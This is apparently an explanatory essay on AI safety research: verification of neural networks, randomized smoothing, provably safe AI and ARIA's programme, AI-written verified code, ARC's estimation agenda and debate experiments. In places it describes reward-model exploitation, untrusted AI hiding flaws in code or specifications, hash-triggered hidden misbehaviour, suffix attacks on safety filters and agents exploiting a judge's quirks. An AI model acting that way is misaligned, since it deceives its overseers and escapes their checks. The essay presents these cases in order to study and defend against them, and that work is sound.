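Two other tools also solved all 186 aircraft cases, including those that once took days, with a limit of about two minutes per case.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but the tool proved every VGG-16 case. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, which makes straight-line bounds less accurate. The transformer test was also harder because its makers had removed the easiest cases.

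Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition, trained this way to sort pictures into ten categories, classified 83.5 per cent of them correctly. For 66 per cent of all the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same if each pixel value changed by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

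Verification tools can have bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from the winning tool as incorrect or unsupported. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but that test set contains few cases with known violations, so it would not expose false proofs. ACT made ten errors on other sets. Most tools also analyse networks as if arithmetic were exact, but real networks round their numbers. The organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

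Industry has shown some interest. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, because aviation authorities require strong evidence before approving such systems. Seven tools solved all 62 of the company's cases.

### Certifying a model by adding noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without any analysis of the weights. Start with any classifier and build a smoothed version of it. The smoothed version adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in the input, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the original gives this label with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, then no change to the input smaller than

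*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed version's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a fraction *p* of a bell curve lies, and the size of a change is its ordinary geometric length.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy inputs, one around the original input and one around the altered input. If the change is small relative to σ, the clouds mostly overlap, so the classifier's answers can't differ much between them. In the worst case, a change of length *r* lowers the probability of the top label from *p* to

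Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ),

which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than *R*.

If *p* is 0.99 and σ is 0.5, the certified radius *R* is 1.16. If pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), this is enough to cover changing one value from black to white. But if the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values that VGG-16 takes as input, each can change by only 0.003, which is less than the 1/255 between neighbouring shades in an ordinary image file.

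The method works for networks of any size, but it needs many runs. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, we can be 99.9 per cent confident that *p* is at least 0.99993, by the same calculation as for a clean test record. This certifies a radius of about 3.8σ. Doubling the radius without changing σ would take about 500 trillion runs. More noise extends the radius but makes the classifier less accurate. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of test images from a standard collection, against changes of length up to 0.5. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so users have to run the network many times on every input.

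Randomized smoothing for text usually deletes words, because Gaussian noise can't be added to them. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2024 using a filter to check both a prompt and shortened copies of it. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of 21 versions must be the original request, so the attack fails if the filter would have caught that request on its own. If the attacker can insert the tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 120 tokens long, the filter must check more than 10²² versions.

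### How far this is from language models

VGG-16 is slightly larger than the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which has 124 million parameters. But VGG-16 is not a transformer, and the proofs for it cover small changes to particular images. The vision transformers in the table had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Another test set, of image-generating networks, included some larger transformers. Its networks had up to 68 million parameters, but each took only five numbers as input. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

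The bounds get worse with depth because each layer widens the errors of the one before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this when they replaced some straight-line bounds with plain intervals to save memory. The final bounds moved by up to about 6 in a network described as having four layers, and by nearly 800 in one with six. Memory is also a constraint because the tool must store adjustable slopes for the undecided neurons as well as the weights.

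Researchers have proved properties of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds on single attention layers of GPT-2, which combine information from different words. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff studied the simpler networks that researchers substitute for parts of a model to interpret it. They bounded how far a substitute's output could differ from that of the part it replaces when someone swaps words in the input for synonyms. Special training reduced this bound by about 90 per cent for one layer of GPT-2.

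The method handles each layer separately and does not yet work for the whole model. Chaining the layers together would require showing that everything one layer can produce lies within the region verified for the next. At the sixth layer, the region the method could handle was about a fifth of the necessary size. Verification also can't help if the property is false, and GPT-2 changed its predicted next word in 21 per cent of the tests that replaced a single word with a synonym.

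A proof about every prompt would be much harder than a proof about synonyms. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that someone who can only query a model may have to try every possible prompt. Reading the weights makes it possible to handle many prompts together, but only if a formula describes them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that proofs of individual properties will become possible for models with billions of parameters. The competition results make this plausible for small changes to an input, but they provide little evidence about properties of a whole conversation.

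### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding how a network works makes it possible to prove something about it with less computation. Their main example was a one-layer transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so running it on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but this would be impossible in practice with 20 numbers instead of four.

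The network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this by bounding, for each possible largest number, how much attention the smaller numbers could attract and how much they could then distort the answer. If the correct answer still scores highest, the proof covers every input that fits the description without running the network on each one. A proof that considers combinations of three numbers instead of four has about 262,000 cases.

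Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and better explanations led to stronger guarantees for a given length of proof. But the shortest proofs guaranteed much less accuracy than the networks actually had. The weights contain many small irregularities that the explanation doesn't cover. In practice these may largely cancel out, but a proof that doesn't examine them individually has to assume that they all push towards a wrong answer. These worst-case errors accumulate from one part of the network to the next, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key obstacle for larger models.

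### The specification problem

Even a tool that could verify the largest language models would need a formula to check them against. Engineers could write one for the aircraft networks because five numbers describe the situation and the system can give only five kinds of advice. For images, researchers verify that small changes to pixels don't change the label, which is useful but doesn't establish that the label is right.

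The sentence classifiers in the competition are an example of trying to verify a property that concerns meaning. In one of the two data sets, the classifier must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. The researchers wanted to prove that the classifier gives the same answer however someone words the question. No formula defines "has the same meaning", so they generated paraphrases, used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier then checked every point in the box.

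This box is a poor substitute for meaning. It contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 violations that α,β-CROWN found across the two data sets may never occur in practice. It can also leave out a paraphrase that nobody thought to generate. The proof covers only the small classifier, not whether the language model turned the sentence into the right numbers.

For alignment, we would want to prove something like

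for every request *q*, Intended(*q*, *M*(*q*)) = TRUE,

where *M*(*q*) is what the model does in response. Nobody knows a formula for "Intended". Developers could replace it with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A verifier might then prove that *M* always gets a high score. But *M* could get a high score by exploiting mistakes in the reward model, and the proof would be equally valid.

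Developers could instead specify narrower properties, such as "the agent never deletes a file outside this folder". These are worth proving, and ordinary software can often enforce them without any analysis of the network. But an agent can satisfy many such rules and still mislead its user, because whether an action misleads someone depends on what that person believes.

### Proving that a plan is safe

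In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose verifying an AI system's actions without proving anything about the network's internals. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the actions meet the specification according to the world model. An AI system could propose a plan, a controller or a program, and people would use it only if it came with a valid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to supply such guarantees.

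An AI system might be asked to design a controller for a water tank that holds 100 units. In the world model, between 0 and 3 units flow in each minute, and an open valve drains 5. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. The AI system proposes opening the valve whenever the level is above 80. If the level starts at or below 80, it can reach at most 83 before the valve opens, and then it falls. This proves that the tank never overflows, without anyone having to examine the AI system.

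If a storm sends in 8 units a minute, the level rises by 3 a minute even with the valve open, and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but the world model was wrong. The specification also has a gap, because a controller that always keeps the valve open would satisfy it but leave the tank empty.

Proofs apply to symbolic models, and Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 LessWrong post, that nobody can build models of the physical world accurate enough to guarantee safety against the most serious threats from AI. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body and of everyone who might be exposed.

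Supporters reply that a world model doesn't need to be exact as long as it is cautious. The tank's designers could allow for an inflow of 20 units a minute and install a larger valve. A monitor could also compare the real inflow with the model and switch to a simple backup controller if they differ. This works well for systems built to be predictable, but less well for an AI system that does open-ended research or gives advice, because a cautious model of how people might react would rule out almost every action. The disagreement therefore depends largely on which tasks people want to give powerful AI systems.

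### ARIA's change of plan

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) based its Safeguarded AI research programme, directed by Dalrymple, on this proposal. When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement on deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

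One part of the programme would have paid a team to develop the machine learning that the method needs. ARIA cancelled that part in 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview published that November (ARIA 2025), Dalrymple said the programme would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because AI companies were likely to develop many of the same abilities soon. Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme.

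Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) sets out the programme's revised plan. ARIA has moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools that help AI systems write and check formal proofs. It has also given up on early international agreement about gatekeepers, which it now considers less likely, and aims to make society more resilient instead. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027.

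This is a substantial retreat from the original aim, though partly a response to faster progress in AI. The programme now mainly uses AI to make other systems trustworthy, and its success would not show that a gatekeeper can control a powerful general-purpose AI system. The choice of cybersecurity also fits Dickson's objection. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the machine that runs it, so engineers can model it far more accurately than they can model a human body.

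There is good evidence that verified software withstands attack. Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which professional attackers failed to break verified components, including some in a piloted helicopter. One of these was seL4, the core of an operating system. But verification was laborious. The original proof for seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years.

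### AI-written programs with machine-checked proofs

If AI systems could write such proofs, verified software might become cheap, and people could rely on a small proof checker instead of trusting the AI system. Suppose a company asks for a program that compresses files, with the specification

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x* for every file *x*.

An AI system writes a program and a proof, and a proof checker confirms that the program will never lose data from any file. People still have to read the specification carefully, because a program that also secretly sends a copy of each file to someone else might satisfy it.

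For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked existing language models to write programs with proofs that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, whose tools fill in many routine proof steps automatically, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the model had to supply more of the proof. The tasks differed between languages, so these rates are not directly comparable. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Most of these programs were far smaller than the seL4 kernel.

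AI systems have become much better at machine-checked proofs since then, as their results in mathematics show. They have also quickly become better at writing software without proofs. Ammann mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists on its own, a task estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The program is nearly twice the size of seL4, but it came without a proof of correctness. Ammann thinks people's ability to verify software has not kept up with AI systems' ability to write it.

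Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the verification competition, is an example of this gap. Two researchers had Claude Code write it over two months. It solved 3,108 cases, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. That is strong evidence from testing, but nobody has proved that the tool itself is correct.

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) addresses this problem for one component of such tools. It uses language models to write the rules that bound the output of each type of layer, like the straight-line bounds on ReLU in the earlier example. A rule is sound only if its bounds are correct for each of the infinitely many possible input ranges. The language models often wrote invalid code, so the method depends on a separate check that each rule is sound.

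For alignment, the main benefit of such proofs is that they limit what an untrusted AI system can hide in the code it writes. The limit is only as good as the specification, and people will be tempted to let an AI system write that too. An untrusted system could then leave out a requirement that its code violates, and the checker would accept the proof. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so part of ARIA's programme is to develop ways for people to examine them, for instance by showing unusual cases that a specification allows.

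## Conjectures about reading a network's behaviour from its weights

A formal proof has to cover the worst case. Gross and colleagues, for instance, had to assume that every irregularity they had not examined in their small transformers pushed towards a wrong answer. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that Christiano founded, wants a kind of argument that may assume such irregularities cancel out unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Such an argument can be wrong, so it yields an estimate rather than a theorem, but it might work for networks far too large to verify.

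### The presumption of independence

Number theorists have long reasoned this way. Near a large number *x*, about one whole number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If whether *n* is prime were independent of whether *n* + 2 is, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln *n*)². Adding this up for all numbers below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs, but there are 8,169.

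The prediction is too low because *n* and *n* + 2 are related. They are either both odd or both even, which doubles the expected number of pairs. Similar facts about divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes then lower it. Together the corrections multiply the prediction by about 1.32, to roughly 8,250 pairs, which is 1 per cent too high. This does not prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, but mathematicians generally find it convincing.

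Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described the method in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). They treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation, and then revise the estimate. They call the result a heuristic argument. They hoped to find formal rules for such arguments, like those logicians have for proofs. The Center later put that goal aside to concentrate on neural networks.

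### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Center's programme depends on the belief that surprising facts about computations have reasons that someone could write down. Its no-coincidence conjecture makes this precise for random reversible circuits, which are built from small steps that can each be undone. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) gives a version for a random reversible circuit *C* that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. This version concerns the property *P*(*C*) that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

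There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the outputs look random, each has a one in 2ⁿ chance of ending in *n* zeros too, so we would expect about 2ⁿ exceptions to the property. The chance of none is about *e*^(−2ⁿ). When *n* is 10, we would expect 1,024 exceptions, and the chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. It would be an extraordinary coincidence for a circuit to have property *P* unless something about its structure explained it.

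According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V* that reads a circuit *C* and an advice string π, such that

- for every *C* with property *P*, some π of polynomial length makes *V*(*C*, π) = 1;
- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no π does.

The advice only has to let *V* check that *C* has some feature that is unusual among random circuits and present in every circuit with the property. This does not have to amount to a proof that *C* has the property, because *V* may accept up to 1 per cent of random circuits, and hardly any of those will have it.

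Obfuscation is an obvious threat, since someone could build a circuit to have property *P* and then try to disguise it as a random one. An algorithm might never detect this on its own, but the advice string could record how the builder made the circuit. The conjecture would be false if some circuits had the property for reasons too complicated to write down briefly. Aaronson suspects that a circuit with such a property will usually have it for some "totally inscrutable" reason.

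Proving or disproving the conjecture would have limited implications for real AI systems. If it is true, short explanations exist, but people might have no practical way to find them. The conjecture covers every circuit with the property, so if it is false, the counterexamples might be circuits that no training process would produce.

### Which random networks the question suits

Christiano was interested in neural networks, but he stated the question for circuits because random networks are harder to deal with. In Aaronson's version for neural networks, the network takes 2*n* input bits and produces *n* numbers. The rare property is that no input makes all *n* numbers negative. If the outputs on different inputs are independent, we again expect 2ⁿ inputs to violate this property.

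For many networks, however, outputs on different inputs are far from independent. Suppose two inputs give a neuron values with correlation *k*. Dunbar and Aaronson show that in a very wide network the correlation one layer later is

𝒞(*k*) = E[σ(*z*₁)σ(*z*₂)] / E[σ(*z*)²],

where σ is the activation function that each neuron applies, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation *k*. With ReLU, two inputs that start with correlation 0 have correlation 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the figure keeps rising towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for every input. That output is unlikely to be negative in all *n* places, so most of these networks have the supposedly rare property, and there is no coincidence left to explain.

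Dunbar and Aaronson proved that the correlation decays to zero exactly when σ is nonlinear and has mean zero over a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets this condition, and so does ReLU once 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, is subtracted from its output. The proof relies on an approximation from physics, and the network may have to be exponentially wider than it is deep. The outputs also retain more dependence than those of reversible circuits.

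The formal conjecture in their paper needs a small repair. It uses *n* input bits for *n* outputs, so a random network should have about one exception on average, and about 37 per cent of random networks would have none. The algorithm *V* could not accept all of these while rejecting 99 per cent of networks. Using 2*n* input bits, as Aaronson did in the talk, avoids the problem. Dunbar and Aaronson don't take a position on whether the conjecture is true.

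### Estimating without trusting samples

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to estimating quantities, such as how often a model fails. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for any architecture and any level of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling on random networks of that architecture. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the Center's researchers admits that nobody has a clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Using a clean test record as evidence about untested inputs breaks this rule, because it assumes that they resemble the tested ones.

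The same account gives an example from number theory. Let λ(*i*) be +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, counting repeated factors. We want the average of λ over all numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. An estimate from a random sample of 1,000 numbers will typically be off by about 0.03.

A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that λ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that its values for different numbers are unrelated, so its first estimate of the average is zero. After checking 1,000 numbers, it adds up their values and divides by 2³⁰ rather than 1,000, because the checked values are no evidence about the rest, and the estimate barely changes. If the presumption is right, the true average is about 0.00003 from zero, which makes this estimate about a thousand times more accurate than sampling. The Riemann hypothesis implies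 that the average is roughly this small.

If the presumption were wrong, the estimator could be badly wrong with little sign of the error. The Center answers that the failure would then have a reason, as it did with the twin primes, and that someone could supply that reason as advice. The matching sampling principle therefore depends on something like the no-coincidence conjecture when it is applied to objects that aren't random.

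### Carrying statistics through a network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the principle on multilayer perceptrons, which alternate weighted sums with an activation function. They drew a network's weights at random, then tried to estimate that network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through it.

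Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the spread of values at each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how the values depart from a Gaussian distribution, for which they are all zero. The version that stops at second order works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean **μ** = 0, variance 1 and no correlations. Their covariance matrix **Σ** is the identity.
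2. At each set of weights **W**, replace **μ** with **Wμ** and **Σ** with **WΣW**ᵀ. Given the statistics so far, this step is exact.
3. At each activation function, treat every neuron's input as Gaussian and calculate the mean and variance of its output. Multiply the covariance between neurons *i* and *j* by *cᵢcⱼ*, where *cᵢ* is the average slope of the activation function at neuron *i*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer, and report **μ**.

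Only the activation step introduces error. Take a tiny network with two independent Gaussian inputs:

*y* = ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − ReLU(*x*₂)).

Each inner neuron has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.68. If the difference were Gaussian, the average of *y* would be 0.33. The true average is 0.28. The method overestimates because the difference is not Gaussian, and is exactly zero a quarter of the time. Higher cumulants can help correct such errors. The errors are also smaller in a wide network, because each neuron adds hundreds of terms and their sum is much closer to Gaussian.

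Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the best version of the method reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε², where *n* is the width and ε is no larger than about 1/*n*. Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². At a width of 1,000, the method would therefore need about a thousandth of the computation that sampling needs, ignoring constants that may be large for deep networks.

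They then measured the error on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. With the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to fourth order. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *K* the highest order, while sampling's error does not grow with depth. The advantage in running time is smaller for now, because minor operations that they have not optimised take up most of the time.

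### Estimating rare outputs

For safety, the most useful quantity to estimate would be the probability of a rare and terrible outcome. Wu and colleagues imitated this by replacing the last activation function with one that outputs 1 only if its input exceeds 3. Their method used about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30 per cent for outputs with a probability of about one in 570,000. Such an output would almost never appear in 5,695 samples, and an estimate based on them is worse than always guessing zero. The method still beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

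Results on trained networks have been less favourable. In *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton asked how often a particular unlikely token would be a small transformer's top prediction. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

Some of their methods searched for inputs that produce the rare token. If a method makes a kind of input 1,000 times more common than it really is, it counts each success on that input as a thousandth of a success, so that the search doesn't inflate the estimate. Other methods recorded the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to them, and extrapolated to the extreme values that would produce the rare token, without ever needing to see it. Both approaches beat plain sampling, but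 searching did better than extrapolating.

Searching for prompts that trigger misbehaviour can't work for every model. Suppose a model misbehaves only if a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a scrambled summary whose value nobody can control, begins with 40 zero bits. No practical search is likely to find such a prompt, but someone who reads the program and treats the hash as random can calculate that about one prompt in a trillion will trigger the misbehaviour. The Center wants to estimate probabilities in cases like this one, which probably did not arise in the small transformers used in the experiment.

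### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, which hosts technical contests, invited others to improve on cumulant propagation. Contestants wrote programs that took the weights of random ReLU networks and estimated the average output of each neuron in the final layer, using no more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The programs could use any method, including sampling. The organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

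Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. There, by contrast, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published write-ups, attributes this to the networks' depth. Errors in the estimated means accumulate because they pass from one layer to the next without shrinking. The advantage of the Center's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method was also unstable.

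One team spent most of its effort on an analytic estimator, which it believed was beating sampling because it had misread a table in the starter kit. When the team finally ran plain sampling through the official scorer, it beat the estimator by a factor of 4.4 (*Variance reduction beats closure refinement*).

Some contestants did better by combining the two approaches. They calculated how active an inner layer should be on average, checked how active it was on their samples, and adjusted the final estimate for the difference. One team cut its error by a factor of 2.4 this way. However, the survey can't explain the best scores, because the leading teams published nothing.

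For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, to give cumulant methods a better chance. At least one team built its entry on the Center's third-order method. The change makes sense if the aim is to improve those methods, but the matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for any architecture, including narrow, deep networks. The Phase 1 results don't refute the principle, since a suitable estimator might exist that no contestant found, but they count against the Center's expectation that such estimators would be the natural winners.

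### From random networks to trained ones

Training gives weights structure, which an estimator designed for random weights will miss. In a small test, Wu and colleagues trained one network to imitate another by minimising an estimate of the error, made without sampling inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimator's guarantees stop applying once the weights are no longer random.

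The Center's plan for large models has four steps:

1. Watch training and record new structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn the record into advice for an estimator.
3. Use the estimator, together with a description of likely inputs, to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

Training against an estimate pushes a model towards whatever the estimator overlooks, so the estimator would have to stay accurate under that pressure.

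The least developed part is how to record structure. The Alignment Research Center's best guess is that structure amounts to some form of compression. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce its weights exactly, but only after an enormous computation. Longer descriptions that run faster might make better advice. The Center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind, and its researcher wrote that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

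The plan involves watching training because the finished weights might be obfuscated, and analysing them alone would then be hopeless. A complete record of training would be huge, so Neyman asked whether a short digest could always replace it. Aaronson has proposed a possible counterexample, in which the training record is a very long number *x* and the finished model is *b*ˣ mod *N*, where *N* is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. Someone who has *x* can also compute *c*ˣ mod *N* for any other number *c*.

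The remainder of *x* on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is a short digest. The maker of a time-lock puzzle uses this shortcut, but nobody knows how to find such a digest without factoring *N*. If training resembled this example, developers might have to keep the whole record, but nothing suggests that it does. The example would also fail if someone built a large quantum computer, which could factor *N*.

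When the inputs are real data, we have to estimate their distribution from samples, because reasoning about the weights cannot reveal, for example, how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. The Center allows this sampling because, although training optimises the model to look good to its developers, nobody has optimised the world that way. In a simple case, suppose the inputs follow a bell curve of known width but unknown centre. We can use samples to estimate the centre, then calculate the model's average behaviour over the whole curve. This is usually more accurate than running the model on the same samples and averaging the results.

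Step 3 also requires a mathematical definition of a catastrophe, or more generally of good behaviour. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. One idea is an AI system that keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. The system would then have to improve the world as judged by the user, without manipulating that judgement. The agenda therefore still faces the specification problem that limits formal verification.

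### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt the agenda. In 2025 he put the agenda's chance of achieving its full ambitions at about zero, while colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

Matolcsi's main worry concerned facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data, and an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But if an explanation may include brute facts, it might also include "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which would hide the deception it is supposed to reveal. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to allow.

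He also doubted that a search for explanations could use its compute well. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A search that rewards deeper explanations might run out of compute rediscovering gravity before it reached anything about deception. Some surprising statements may also have no short explanation. Matolcsi's example was the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square tables of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians believe that such tables exist for every size divisible by four, but the Center's researchers could find no simple argument for this.

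Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. At the time of Matolcsi's criticism, the Center had been willing to treat even some logical facts as brute, that is, to accept them without explanation. One example was how much a queen is worth in chess. The Center now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept brute facts only about data from the outside world. Those facts should be as simple as possible. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a good learning method would not accept it as brute.

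The Center now wants one explanation, about as large as the model, that helps an estimator answer typical questions about the model. It also no longer plans to divide a budget between explanations of different behaviours. The single explanation would leave unimportant details to the estimator, which could use more computing time for harder questions.

This reply distinguishes more clearly between what needs explaining and what doesn't, but it makes the task larger. In 2025, Matolcsi did not think it feasible to explain everything a model computes. Christiano accepts that the agenda now looks more ambitious, but argues that the difficulty has moved to the early steps, so failure would show sooner. The Center would still have to separate facts about data from facts about computation in real models, which it has not yet tried to do.

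### Christiano's odds and Anthropic's change of course

Christiano returned to the Center in 2026 as its executive director. He estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presented the Center's work as a backup for that case. He gave the Center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He thought the Center's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

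These odds depend on two separate claims. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they found by hand, but gradient descent finds far more complicated ones.

Christiano sees a significant chance that, if the Center is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months. The clearest sign would be an inability to explain networks trained on fully defined tasks, such as predicting what a Python program will do. These tasks do not depend on facts about the outside world, so the failure could not be blamed on messy real data.

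Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving in the opposite direction, from complete explanations of networks towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms fully, but was making good progress in translating its internal activity into text. According to Lindsey, tools for this translation are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

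This is some evidence against Christiano's second bet, since a well-funded team with access to leading models found complete explanation too hard to keep as its priority. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's team wanted explanations that people could understand, whereas the Center expects its explanations to be unreadable and wants a computer to find them and an estimator to use them. Still, Anthropic can already check its translations against a working model, while the Center's estimators have their best results on untrained networks.

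## Experiments that put the theory to the test

Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the debaters, the judge and the question, so Irving and colleagues left it to be tested by experiment. In most experiments, the researchers know the correct answers and the judge does not, so the researchers can measure how often the judge is right. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer without an opponent. Comparing debate with consultancy shows whether adding an opponent helps the judge.

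Researchers can put the judge at a disadvantage by withholding information, such as the text of a story, or by choosing a judge less skilled than the debaters. Overseeing a very capable AI system is mostly a problem of skill, because people may see everything the system has done and still not be able to tell whether it is right.

### Judges who cannot see the evidence

The 2018 debate paper included one experiment. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two debaters who saw the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 59.4 per cent when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

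Random pixels are a weak baseline because a single honest helper could also choose better ones. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) adds a comparison with consultancy. Here an agent names what the image shows, and the judge sees four of the image's 36 cells. The researchers first trained the judge on random cells and then froze it. The strongest consultant picked the combination of answer and cells that made the judge most confident, which often exploited a quirk of the judge. Across six sets of images, answers chosen under debate were correct more often than the consultant's, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points.

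But averaging the judge's verdicts over random selections of cells did nearly as well as debate, which never beat that average by more than 2.9 points. The researchers then trained the judge on the evidence that each protocol produced and told it which answer the agent had named. Consultancy now reached 94.4 per cent on handwritten digits, and the best form of debate reached 94.1 per cent. In this game, debate mainly protected an untrained judge from manipulation. The results showed little sign of the extra power that debate gains from replies to replies in the PSPACE theorem, perhaps because four patches of an image leave little to argue about.

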